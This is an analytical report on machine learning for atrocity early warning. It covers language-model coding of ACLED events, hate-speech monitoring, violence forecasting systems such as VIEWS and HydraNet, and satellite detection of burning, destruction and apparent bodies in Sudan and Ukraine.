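| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 of 339 | 6 of 362 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 of 339 | 1 of 362 |
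| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 of 339 | 3 of 362 |

The two specially trained models did far better, but the test suited them. All six models read ACLED's own notes, in which a researcher had already gathered the reports and summarised the event, and these two had been trained on thousands of notes in the same style. Their scores measure how well they classify events and provide little evidence of how they would handle raw news. AfroConfliBERT also showed signs of relying on shortcuts. In 8 of 20 events that Muki and Owolabi examined closely, a punctuation mark influenced the model more than any other part of the text.

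Gemma's errors all ran in one direction. It labelled 18.29 percent of Cameroon's battles as attacks on civilians and never did the reverse.

Muki and Owolabi also report a bias by type of actor. In Nigeria, the two trained models applied the label "violence against civilians" to state forces' events about 31 percentage points less often than to those of other armed groups. Most of this gap must already be in ACLED's labels. Half of the 1,000 events involved state forces, and a model that is 97 percent accurate makes about 30 errors, which would add only about six points even if every error widened the gap. State forces in the sample may have attacked civilians less often, or ACLED's sources may describe their violence differently.

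A better check is to count how many of the real attacks on civilians each model recognised. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised attacks by state forces 22.5 points less often than attacks by other groups. The gap was 12.5 points for OLMo and 6.6 for AfroConfliLLAMA, while Llama showed no gap. In Cameroon, OLMo was better at recognising attacks by the state than attacks by other groups. Some models overlook state violence, but a user would have to test for this in each country.

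Loaded wording also changed the results. Muki and Owolabi inserted phrases into the notes and counted how often the label changed. "Violating human rights" changed it in four of only six cases in Cameroon (66.7 percent). The Nigerian results are firmer, with 114 trials for each phrase. "Unprovoked" changed 21.1 percent of labels and "using excessive force" 19.3 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for neutral edits such as replacing "said" with "stated". An unprovoked ambush of soldiers is still a battle, though a careful human coder might also take such phrases as evidence. The trained models changed their labels much less often. Armies, rebels and activists all write press releases, so any of them could influence a record that relied on a general-purpose model, even if they reported the facts correctly.

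### What coding errors do to a warning

In a district with 100 battles and 10 attacks on civilians in a month, a model with Gemma's error rate in Cameroon would mislabel about 18 of the battles as attacks on civilians. Even if it caught all 10 real attacks, nearly two thirds of the 28 attacks it recorded would be false. A monthly count of 28 instead of 10 could look like the start of a campaign against civilians. If the false records listed a rebel group as the attacker, they could also help a government justify a crackdown.

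The opposite error is to record a killing of civilians as a battle. This can happen when soldiers shoot villagers and the army announces that it has killed militants in a clash. The count of violence against civilians then omits those deaths, and any forecast based on that count will be too low.

I think this second error is more dangerous, because ordinary review is less likely to catch it. An analyst can read 28 reported attacks and throw out the false ones, but few organisations would reread 100 battles to look for a massacre among them. They could help guard against this error by having people check every "battle" in which only one side suffered deaths.

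### Do larger models do better?

Muki and Owolabi chose small models because they are cheap and quick to run. Semnani and colleagues tested a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on ACLED-coded news articles in 20 languages. Given only instructions, it scored an F1 of 79.6 out of 100 for the type of event. The best of the smaller models the researchers trained on ACLED's data scored 87.5, but GPT-4o did better than all of them in Burmese and Somali.

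Identifying the actors was much harder. The models had to choose from a list of 10,707 groups and kinds of people, many of which have no Wikipedia page. The best system using GPT-4o scored 45.7, against 82.7 for the best trained model. But for actors that had not appeared in the training data, no trained model scored above 12.6, and the best result from any system was 30.4. Early warning often depends on noticing a new militia, so this step still needs people who know the area.

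GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its scores are probably a poor guide to today's leading models, which are far more capable. Newer projects already use language models for the whole task. *GENOME* (Dell’Orto and Kommandeur, 2026) uses them to extract events from newswires, partly to replace POLECAT, an automated dataset that stopped updating in 2024. The two datasets agreed closely on conflict events during the five months in which they overlapped, but both are automated and could share the same mistakes.

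For now, the best-supported use is to help human coders. In tests by Gu and colleagues, experts worked 25 percent faster when they could see a language model's suggestions, and they accepted about 60 percent of them. They accepted the model's answer for the country 92 percent of the time, but for the exact location only 40 percent. Replacing the experts would end the supply of new examples that specialised models learn from. ACLED forbids anyone to use its data to train an AI system that would substitute for it.

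### Monitoring incitement and hate speech

Perpetrators often prepare the public for violence by describing the victims as vermin or as a deadly threat. Monitoring such speech could therefore give warning before any attacks occur. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories such as "hate speech" and "other".

Build Up's *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) describes how peacebuilders and data scientists built classifiers for Kenya and Sudan. The peacebuilders helped define the problem and labelled example posts. The data scientists trained small language models on those labels and tested them on posts left out of training. Build Up reports fewer errors caused by missing cultural context. This approach requires local work in each country, and the classifiers need new examples as slang changes.

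Performance also varies greatly by language. In the news test by Semnani and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 55.0 for identifying the type of event in English, 37.8 in Burmese and 24.0 in Somali. GPT-4o scored 72.2, 71.4 and 80.4 in the same languages. The mix of events differed between languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a small model can perform badly in languages that a larger one handles well. The test used edited news articles. Social media posts are harder to classify because of their irregular spelling, sarcasm and mixed languages. The test also did not include Amharic or Tigrinya, two of the main languages of the war in northern Ethiopia, so a monitoring team there would need to test its own classifier before relying on it.

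Low base rates cause false alarms here too. If 1,000 of a million posts called for violence, a classifier that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would flag 900 real calls for violence and about 50,000 harmless posts. Human reviewers would still have far less to read, but the number of flagged posts would not be a reliable measure of danger.

Coded language is harder to detect than explicit hate speech. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM called Tutsis "cockroaches", which a list of banned words could include. But it also urged listeners to go to "work", meaning to kill, and that word is too common to flag every time. Monitors also have to record and transcribe radio broadcasts, often in a language for which speech recognition is poor. They mostly can't see private messaging groups unless a member passes on what was said. If organisers move from public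 pages to private groups, monitors may see less hate speech just as the danger rises.

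## Forecasting violence month by month

Forecasters use event data, which record past violence, to estimate how much violence there will be in a given place next month or next year. These estimates are more specific than the yearly country rankings. The best-known system of this kind is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) develop together. It publishes new forecasts every month, covering up to three years ahead.

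### How VIEWS makes a forecast

The researchers start with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's counts of deaths and, according to PRIO, add data on economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. They sort all the data by month and place. Some forecasts cover whole countries, while others cover Africa and the Middle East in more detail, on a grid of squares about 55 kilometres across at the equator.

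The team then trains several smaller models. Each pairs a group of input variables with an algorithm, according to the VIEWS documentation. Random forests and XGBoost are common choices in this field. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In training, the program compares what was known in a given month with the deaths that followed some months later.

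Finally, the team combines the smaller models' forecasts into one, called an ensemble. If one model predicts 60 deaths in a country and another predicts 150, and 100 people die, the average of 105 is closer than either forecast. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when they all lack the same information.

### The 2026 forecast so far

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. The 2024 result is a precision and recall of 70 percent, far higher than any ranking of mass-killing risk achieves. But the task is much easier, because most wars last longer than a year. Repeating the previous year's list would get many of the ten right, so VIEWS's score would be more informative alongside the score for that list.

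The 2026 forecast used data up to October 2025. Our World in Data, which republishes the Uppsala counts, has preliminary figures for the first half of 2026 that allow a partial check.

| Country | Forecast battle deaths, all of 2026 | Recorded, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | fewer than 900 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | at least 1,506 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 177 |
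| Lebanon | not in the top ten | 4,365 |

The Pakistani figure counts only combatants. The one for Palestine/Israel is an upper limit, because internal conflicts across the whole Middle East caused 5,394 recorded deaths, all but about 870 of them in Lebanon and Yemen. Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* warns that Uppsala may revise these counts, and the early figures are often too low.

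Even so, VIEWS clearly and seriously underestimated the deaths in Lebanon. Lebanon had more recorded deaths in six months than VIEWS had forecast for the whole year in any country except Ukraine and Palestine/Israel. The forecast for Lebanon can't have been higher than the 1,200 deaths forecast for Burkina Faso, which ranked tenth. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah joined the war on 2 March, according to Ronen Argov's *Data, February 28, 2026* (2026).

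Human analysts had picked up a sign of this. ACLED's *Middle East Overview February 2026* (2026) reported that Hezbollah's leader had said on 26 January that the group would "not be neutral" if Iran was attacked. A reader could see how an attack on Iran might lead to war in Lebanon, although ACLED also described the constraints on Hezbollah and did not predict war. The speech came too late for the original VIEWS forecast. A later update would probably not have reflected it either, because none of the inputs PRIO lists would register a spoken threat.

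### Battle deaths and killings of civilians

These headline forecasts cover "state-based" conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The death counts include civilians killed in the fighting but exclude one-sided violence, the deliberate killing of civilians. Uppsala counts one-sided violence separately, and it matters most for atrocity warning.

The omission can be very large. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) puts deaths from one-sided violence at about 76,500 in 2025, more than five times the previous year's figure and nearly a third of all deaths in organised violence. The massacres in El Fasher were the main reason. VIEWS forecast 4,300 deaths in Sudan for 2026, but that figure does not measure the risk of another such massacre.

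The Democratic Republic of Congo shows the same problem on a smaller scale. In the first half of 2026 it had 545 recorded deaths from state-based conflict and 982 from one-sided violence. It was not among the ten countries in the VIEWS forecast. Even a perfect forecast of battle deaths would have missed most of the killing there.

One-sided violence also varies much more from year to year than war does. The preliminary worldwide count for the first half of 2026 is 2,937. Even if later revisions multiply that several times, it will remain far below the 2025 figure, so last year's total is a poor guide to this year's.

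### A neural network that forecasts one-sided violence

An earlier version of VIEWS, from 2020, did forecast one-sided violence. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, tried to improve on it with HydraNet, a neural network trained only on data about past deaths.

HydraNet treats the history of violence like a film. Each frame is a map for one month, and each pixel is a grid square. Where a colour image stores red, green and blue, each square stores deaths from three types of violence: state-based conflict, fighting between non-state groups, and one-sided violence. The network works with the logarithm of each count:

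magnitude = ln(deaths + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 0 to 100 deaths is 4.6 units, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 is 0.1. Training therefore gives much more weight to a new outbreak than to the same number of extra deaths in a major war.

HydraNet processes the monthly maps in order. Small filters slide over each map and pick up patterns, such as violence spreading into neighbouring squares, while a memory carries forward the history of each square. After the last known month, HydraNet predicts the next map, then uses that prediction as the input for the following one, and so on for 36 months. For each type of violence, it gives a probability and an expected number of deaths.

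It also repeats every forecast 128 times with random parts of the network switched off, to show how uncertain the result is. This could be valuable for atrocity warning, because a planner would want to know whether an average of ten deaths means ten in every run, or 1,280 in one run and none in the other 127. But von der Maase has so far tested only the averages, so nobody knows yet how far to trust the spread across runs.

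To test HydraNet, he trained it on data up to the end of 2015 and had it forecast violence in Africa from 2016 to 2018. His main measure was average precision. To calculate it, a researcher ranks every square in every month from most to least likely to see violence, then works down the list. At each entry where violence occurred, the researcher notes what share of the entries so far had violence, then averages those shares. Random guessing would score about 0.005, because about one square in 200 sees violence in a given month.

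| Measure | No-change forecast | VIEWS 2020 | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, one-sided violence | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| AUC, one-sided violence | 0.61 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Brier score, one-sided violence (lower is better) | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Average precision, state-based conflict | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |

Von der Maase describes HydraNet as the new state of the art, but for one-sided violence it beat VIEWS on only one of the three measures. A forecaster who gave every square a zero chance of violence would have a Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) of about 0.005, better than HydraNet's 0.007. HydraNet's probabilities are evidently unreliable as they stand, perhaps because the training put extra weight on rare events. The model is more useful for ranking places by risk than for estimating how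 likely violence is in any of them.

An average precision of 0.162 is about 30 times better than chance but still low. The test also counts a single death as an event, so predicting one murder scores the same as predicting a massacre. Results for one-sided violence varied widely from month to month, which von der Maase attributes to sparse and irregular data.

### The hard problem

HydraNet can compete with VIEWS while using only past deaths because, as von der Maase notes, past violence is the strongest predictor of future violence that researchers have. This creates what the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the hard problem of conflict prediction. Models do well where there has been recent violence and worst where there has been none, even though prevention could achieve most in countries still at peace.

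Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a failure to predict new wars. Suppose 20 of 170 countries are at war. A year later, 18 of those wars continue and three new ones have begun. A forecaster who predicted no change would have a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 86 percent, but would have missed every new war. A model that also caught one of the three new wars would raise recall by only five points, but it would be far more useful to a mediator. Forecasters should report separate scores for places with no recent violence.

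A first outbreak of violence is even harder to forecast than the fighting in Lebanon, because a model has less data on past conflict to use. Israel and Hezbollah had already fought a war in Lebanon in 2024.

Atrocities are also hard to forecast within existing wars, because a model may correctly identify a region as violent without predicting when an armed group will turn from fighting its enemies to killing civilians. Battle deaths don't necessarily rise first, and a town that surrenders without much fighting may be in great danger.

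Mueller and Rauh look for other signals in the news, since the topics that newspapers cover may shift before violence starts. According to Schincariol's *The geometry of conflict* (2026), their ConflictForecast project shows users which topics raised or lowered a country's estimated risk. News is less useful for local forecasts. Von der Maase points out that articles mostly cover national events, so they give little sign of which district is in danger.

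### Language models as forecasters

In principle, language models should suit the hard problem. They have learned from accounts of most of the world's conflicts, and they can use speeches and rumours, which tables of deaths leave out. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, published in July 2026, the computer scientist Poli Nemkova tested whether two language models could predict escalation from what they had learned in training.

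She suspected that they would have less information about conflicts that the English-language press neglects. For 22 countries, she divided the number of English-language news articles about conflict by the number of events in ACLED's data, from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event, South Sudan 1.02, Ukraine 4.21 and Israel 63.9. The highest ratio on the list was 224 times the lowest.

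Nemkova then asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country over a given 30 days would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. At first she gave them only the country's name and the dates. For comparison she trained a logistic regression on eleven features of the preceding weeks, such as total deaths, the number of events and whether violence was rising. She did not include the country's identity among the features. Violence escalated in 132 of the 660 test cases.

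The table gives F1 scores, with the countries grouped by press coverage.

| Forecaster | All 660 cases | Least covered (53 of 210 escalated) | Middle (74 of 330) | Most covered (5 of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama, name and dates only | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates only | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
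| Llama, with event counts | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

GPT-4o did no better overall than a forecaster who always says "yes". Llama's score was closer to the regression's, but it achieved this by raising far more alarms. Based on its precision and recall, Llama raised about 456 alarms, of which 110 were right. The regression raised about 256, of which 78 were right.

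Both models' answers seemed to depend on the country rather than the month. Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from the four most-covered ones, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. A warning that never changes doesn't help anyone decide when to act, even if the country is dangerous.

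Nemkova attributes this to uneven press coverage, though she acknowledges she cannot prove it. Her country-by-country results weaken that explanation, because Llama also answered "yes" for every month in Ukraine, Sudan, Haiti and Israel, and Israel had the most coverage of all. A country's reputation for violence would explain Llama's answers better than the number of articles about it.

The models mostly did worse when Nemkova gave them the number of conflict events in three earlier months. Llama's overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252, and GPT-4o's halved. The exception was the most-covered group, where GPT-4o now caught three of the five escalations.

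Nemkova concludes that the models cannot interpret such evidence, but the comparison was uneven because only the regression had data on recent deaths. The models had to forecast whether deaths would rise above a recent level without being given that level. They received counts of events, not deaths, and the counts stopped before the most recent weeks. The experiment does show that adding a few numbers to a prompt can make a forecast worse, so anyone building such a tool should test it with and without the numbers.

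### Fuller evidence and newer models

A second study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026), gave the same two models much more information. It used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, dating from late 2023 to early 2026. For each case, the models received 60 days of ACLED statistics, social and economic indicators, and the forecasts of two conventional machine-learning models, and had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130 percent of the two-week baseline.

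Llama scored an F1 of 0.278 when it answered straight away, and only about 0.30 when asked to reflect on its answer. The best method raised F1 to 0.379 and recall from 39 to 68 percent. It had the model name its main source of uncertainty, such as conflicting reports or too little evidence, and then follow a fixed rule for handling it. If the reports conflicted, for instance, the model had to compare them one by one.

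Violence escalated in 65 of the 310 cases, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.347. Llama's first attempt scored lower than this, and its best result, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.322 to 0.436, was not clearly better. About three quarters of the alarms in its best result were still false.

It is also unclear how much the diagnosis itself contributed. When the researchers picked the type of uncertainty at random, F1 was 0.338, and the difference from the full method was not statistically significant. The gains were concentrated in Myanmar, where F1 rose from 0 to 0.353, and Ukraine, where it rose from 0.167 to 0.500. In Ethiopia, F1 rose only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.167.

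Today's models would probably do better. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and neither could search the news in these tests. Evidence from that year already suggested that search helps. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that looked up news articles before answering questions from forecasting contests, and it was nearly as accurate as the human crowd.

Success in such contests may not carry over to atrocity warning, because contest questions tend to concern events that many journalists follow, while a threatened district may have no reporter. A convincing test would give a current model news search and record its forecasts before the events, so that no article could reveal the outcome. It would then compare those forecasts with those from VIEWS and a simple regression.

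### What machine learning adds to simple rules

Machine learning clearly improves on the assumption that nothing will change. In von der Maase's test, both VIEWS and HydraNet more than doubled the average precision of a no-change forecast for one-sided violence. Newer models may do better still. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* that their model forecasts more accurately than VIEWS from one to twelve months ahead, with the largest gains on the local grid.

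Most of that skill comes from following violence that has already begun. Recent deaths and nearby fighting contributed most to the forecasts by Iacus and colleagues. The slow-moving factors behind the yearly risk rankings added little over these short periods. A ranking may therefore help identify a peaceful country worth watching, while a monthly forecast may be better at following a war from one district to the next.

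The advantage in lead time shrinks quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. HydraNet's average precision for state-based conflict fell from about 0.6 at the start of the forecast to below 0.25 by the end of the third year. A government can use forecasts for the later months to plan budgets, but they are much weaker evidence for sending staff or supplies to a particular place.

Local maps can also look more exact than they are. On the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only seven squares reached that level. Schincariol compares the forecast to a blurred copy of the previous year's map. His own method, which searches history for sequences of violence shaped like the current one and projects what followed them, predicted eight such squares. This is one example that he chose himself, though he also reports better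 accuracy overall. An analyst using his method can look up the past episodes behind a forecast and judge whether they resemble the present one.

Each square covers about 3,000 square kilometres and may include dozens of villages. An aid agency could reasonably use such a map to decide which parts of a country at war to prepare for next. It should not treat an empty square as safe, because without recorded violence these models can barely distinguish a place at peace from one about to be attacked for the first time.

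## Detecting attacks and mass graves from satellites

Satellites can record an attack in a district with no reporters and no recent violence, where forecasting models are weakest. Attackers burn houses, dig trenches and park vehicles in the open, which changes how the ground looks from above. Software can search a whole region for some of these changes, but in El Fasher, human analysts identified what appeared to be bodies.

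### What different satellites record

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they can't image the ground at night or through cloud. Many also record near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect strongly. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, which works at night and through cloud but produces grainy images that are hard to read by eye. Heat sensors measure infrared radiation from the ground and can detect a fire much smaller than the area covered by one pixel, because flames radiate so intensely.

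| Satellite data | Type | Width of one pixel on the ground | How often | Cost | Can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS and VIIRS (NASA) | Heat | 375 m to 1 km | Several times a day | Free | Larger fires while they burn |
| Sentinel-1 (EU) | Radar | 10 m | Every 6 to 12 days | Free | Collapsed buildings |
| Sentinel-2 (EU) | Optical | 10 m | Every 5 to 10 days | Free | Burn scars, vegetation |
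| PlanetScope (Planet Labs) | Optical | 3 m | Almost daily | Paid | Burnt houses, smoke |
| Sharpest commercial satellites (Vantor, Airbus) | Optical | 0.3 to 0.5 m | Mostly on order | Expensive | Vehicles, graves, objects the size of a body |

A body 1.7 metres long spans five or six pixels in the sharpest images, enough to appear as a pale streak that may bend in the middle. In a PlanetScope image it fills less than one pixel.

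Investigators usually combine several kinds of data. In May 2026 the Centre for Information Resilience, a group of open-source investigators, mapped fires around the Sudanese town of Kauda using NASA heat data, Planet and Sentinel images, and social media footage. According to allAfrica's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Splintering and Burning of Kauda* (2026), burn scars appeared first on farmland west of the airport, then at a settlement to the east, and by 16 May, two weeks after the first fires, at two more. The investigators concluded from the spread and timing of the fires that this was a sustained campaign.

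Most of this work relies on change detection, comparing a new image with an earlier one or with an average of earlier ones, called a baseline. In the simplest version, a computer subtracts each pixel's old brightness from its new brightness and marks the large differences. Harvests, floods and shadows also change how the ground looks, and a one-pixel misalignment between two images can make the edge of every roof look new. Analysts reduce these errors by comparing images from the same time of year and using several years of images for the baseline.

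### Automatic fire detection in Sudan

In *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025), Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart tested a machine-learning program that needs no labelled examples of burnt villages. This is useful in a war, when few such examples exist.

The program is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It reduces each tile of 32 by 32 pixels, about 96 metres across, to 128 numbers. The researchers trained it on 233 satellite scenes of floods, burn scars and other disasters, none of them chosen to show the war in Sudan. The network had to learn which features of a landscape matter most in order to keep its rebuilding errors small.

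The researchers then compressed each Sudanese tile twice, once from before a reported attack and once from after it, and compared the two lists of numbers, a and b:

distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The distance is zero when the two lists have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. Tiles whose distance is above a chosen threshold count as burnt. This method is less sensitive to lighting and sensor noise than comparing individual pixels.

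The test covered five incidents from April and May 2024. The last column gives the F1 score of IR-MAD, the best of three older statistical methods.

| Place | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market, Omdurman | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| El Fasher | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Muqrin | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Jaranga | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
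| Sarafaya | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The program found between two thirds and four fifths of the burnt tiles, and 20 to 40 percent of its alarms were false. Most false alarms came from debris or the scars of earlier fires, which is a serious problem in a city that attackers burn repeatedly. Most of the fires it missed were too small to show up in three-metre pixels.

Results arrive 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the picture. Waiting for Planet's data takes 18 to 20 of those hours, while the neural network and the final processing take one or two, so faster software would hardly speed up a warning.

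These scores come from favourable conditions. Atwal and colleagues chose incidents that others had already reported and verified, and that had a cloud-free image within 24 hours. At most, just under a tenth of the tiles in each scene were burnt, which is far more than in an ordinary stretch of Darfur. If a tenth of the tiles at Sarafaya had burnt, its scores would mean that the program wrongly flagged about 2.3 percent of the unburnt tiles. At those rates, if a team ran the program over 100,000 tiles (about 920 square kilometres), of which 100 had burnt, it would find 83 of them and could raise some 2,300 false alarms. The researchers intend the program for checking reported incidents, and their evidence supports that use much better than an unguided search.

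### Mapping damaged buildings in Ukraine with radar

Radar suits slower monitoring over wider areas. A wall and the ground beside it together return a strong echo, which changes when the wall collapses. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to estimate damage to buildings across the whole country from free Sentinel-1 data.

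They began with damage that analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, had marked by eye. They trained a random forest to tell the echoes of damaged places from those of undamaged ones, using 2020 as the baseline and comparing it with successive three-month periods. The program gives each ten-metre square a probability of damage, and the researchers then overlay a public map of building outlines. The choice of threshold makes a large difference:

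| Probability needed to count as damaged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| 0.655 | 90.3% | 46.5% |

An aid agency searching for overlooked damage might choose the lower threshold and accept that a third of the alarms are false. Dietrich and colleagues preferred the higher threshold for their national map, although it misses more than half the damage.

That map marks over 400,000 buildings, about 2.7 percent of the total, as probably damaged in the first two years of the war. This figure is uncertain because, in the test, the higher threshold also wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of undamaged locations. If the same error rate applied to every building in Ukraine, false alarms alone could produce the national figure. The real error rate for buildings may well be lower, because the test took the highest reading from nine neighbouring squares. The geographical pattern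 is more convincing than the total, since the share of buildings marked as damaged reaches 42.6 percent around Bakhmut, which saw months of fighting, and stays low in the west.

The program missed some small buildings and mistook farmland for destruction, so the researchers needed the building outlines. Both errors would matter in Darfur, where attackers burn small rural houses surrounded by fields.

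Later work has tried to do without the human labels. Atwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Racek and colleagues that uses an unsupervised method to detect destroyed buildings in public radar images. Such a method is easier to start using in a new war, but researchers still need verified cases to measure how often it is wrong.

### How Yale's lab reads images of Darfur

Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab has monitored Sudan since May 2023. It publishes short reports, each built on a comparison of images over time.

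**Burnt villages.** A March 2026 report covers 41 farming communities near El Fasher that the RSF razed between 31 March and 12 June 2024. Just Security's *Report Offers New Evidence of Starvation Crimes in Darfur* (2026), written by unpaid advisers to the lab, describes the method. The analysts used NASA's heat detections from 2019 to 2023 as a baseline. Farmland within two kilometres of the attacked villages accounted for 1.7 percent of the detections in the wider area during those years and 35 percent in 2024. A bad wildfire year would have increased fires elsewhere too, so this share would have changed much less.

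The lab then checked whether people had come back. It used a standard measure of greenness:

vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Plants absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so the index rises as vegetation thickens. In 40 of the 41 villages, plants had spread over ground that livestock and farmers normally keep bare, and the lab found that rainfall alone was unlikely to explain the growth. The average area of crops around the burnt communities fell from 7.16 square kilometres to 1.25. The images showed no sign of daily life in 28 communities and reduced activity in five.

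The lab later applied the greenness measure to El Fasher itself. In early 2026 vegetation in the city was 9 percent above its pre-war average, according to Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026). Vegetation had increased least in the neighbourhood where most of the remaining residents live.

Construction of an earthen wall around El Fasher began on 9 May 2025, and by 27 August the wall was more than 31 kilometres long, according to allAfrica's *RSF Erect 31 Km 'Kill Box' Berm in North Darfur*. The lab published these measurements about two months before the city fell. Images from 6 and 24 July in BBC's *Barrier being built around besieged Sudan city, satellite images show* show a section being built through the village of Alsen. By October the wall was complete at 57 kilometres, according to BBC's *War crimes alert as food runs out in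 besieged Sudan city*, and the lab had counted more than 60 new burial mounds in one area within two weeks.

An earthen wall around a city can protect the people inside or trap them. The lab inferred from this wall's route, the RSF's control of the land it crossed, and the siege that it would trap civilians. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* reports that the Sudanese army began the wall and the RSF completed it, so the wall's location alone was not enough to establish who built each section.

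The RSF captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025. In images from that day to 1 November, the lab found 150 new clusters of objects whose size, shape and day-to-day changes were consistent with human remains. At a former children's hospital that the RSF used for detention, the analysts saw a line of people one day and a pile in the corner the next, the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, told ABC News (2025). Middle East Eye reports that white objects at another hospital had the dimensions of bodies lying flat and bent at the waist or knee.

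The analysts watched the clusters until 28 November. By then 108 had changed in size, including 57 that had disappeared. According to Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’*, the lab also recorded reddish ground in 38 places, 33 of them linked to clusters, as well as at least 20 cases of burning and eight areas of disturbed earth. These changes helped the lab rule out that the clusters were rubble, since debris elsewhere in the city did not burn, disappear or become buried in this way. That argument is weaker for the 42 clusters that stayed the same size.

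The evidence for one cluster is unusually strong. RSF fighters posted a video of the execution of ten detainees beside the wall on 31 October. The lab worked out where they filmed it and found a pile in the same position and orientation on a satellite image from that day, according to Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025). The article's headline overstates the finding, because the 150 sites were clusters on the surface and only the eight areas of disturbed earth could be mass graves. The lab said it could not establish with high confidence that all eight were.

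### How much of this was AI?

| Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fires | NASA's programs flag unusually hot pixels | Compare the flags with sharper images and local reports |
| Measuring farmland | Dynamic World, a machine-learning map from Google and the World Resources Institute, classifies land cover | Choose the baseline and interpret the change |
| Measuring vegetation | A fixed formula | Judge whether it shows that residents have gone |
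| Identifying bodies, graves and vehicles | No automated search in published accounts | Examine the images, follow them over time and match them with videos and testimony |

Software helped most in the study of the villages, where it could summarise years of data over a large area. According to the published accounts, people interpreted the images of the piles in El Fasher. Atwal and colleagues note that analysts still assess much war damage by eye, and used the Yale lab's reports to check the labels in their test.

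Nobody has measured the precision of the lab's readings in El Fasher, because that would require an independent team to visit the sites. A program that searches for bodies would be equally hard to check, and it would have few confirmed examples to learn from. Machine learning could more easily help by flagging images for analysts to examine closely.

The choice of where to look can also introduce bias. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, which draws on work in South Sudan, warns that mapping models may learn where people are able to report violence instead of where the danger is greatest. Satellites could help correct this because they also pass over districts that produce no reports. But the highest-resolution satellites mostly photograph places that customers have already heard about and requested.

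### What an image cannot show

A pale object of the right size in a satellite image may be a body, but the image doesn't show the person's name, ethnicity or occupation. One of the four patterns the lab described in El Fasher was death in or near military facilities, so some clusters may be soldiers' bodies. The killers are also hard to identify. The lab found vehicles consistent with the RSF's near 31 of the 150 clusters. For the others, it had to rely on videos, witnesses and who controlled the area.

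**Intent.** Just Security considers the evidence on the 41 villages consistent with genocide, but says the lab's tools cannot establish the specific intent that the crime requires. The purpose of military preparations is also hard to establish from images. Radio Dabanga's *Yale researchers warn of major military build-up at Ethiopian base* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the lab counted about 100 newly arrived light vehicles at an Ethiopian army base near the Sudanese border, and concluded that an RSF attack on the city of Ed Damazin had become more likely. The count showed that a force was assembling, but the analysts relied on their knowledge of the war to identify its likely target.

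Satellites cannot detect executions, rape or deaths in detention that happen indoors. Witnesses described door-to-door killings in El Fasher, and satellites could record those victims only if someone moved the bodies outside. If killers leave the dead in their homes, a massacre might produce no visible clusters of bodies.

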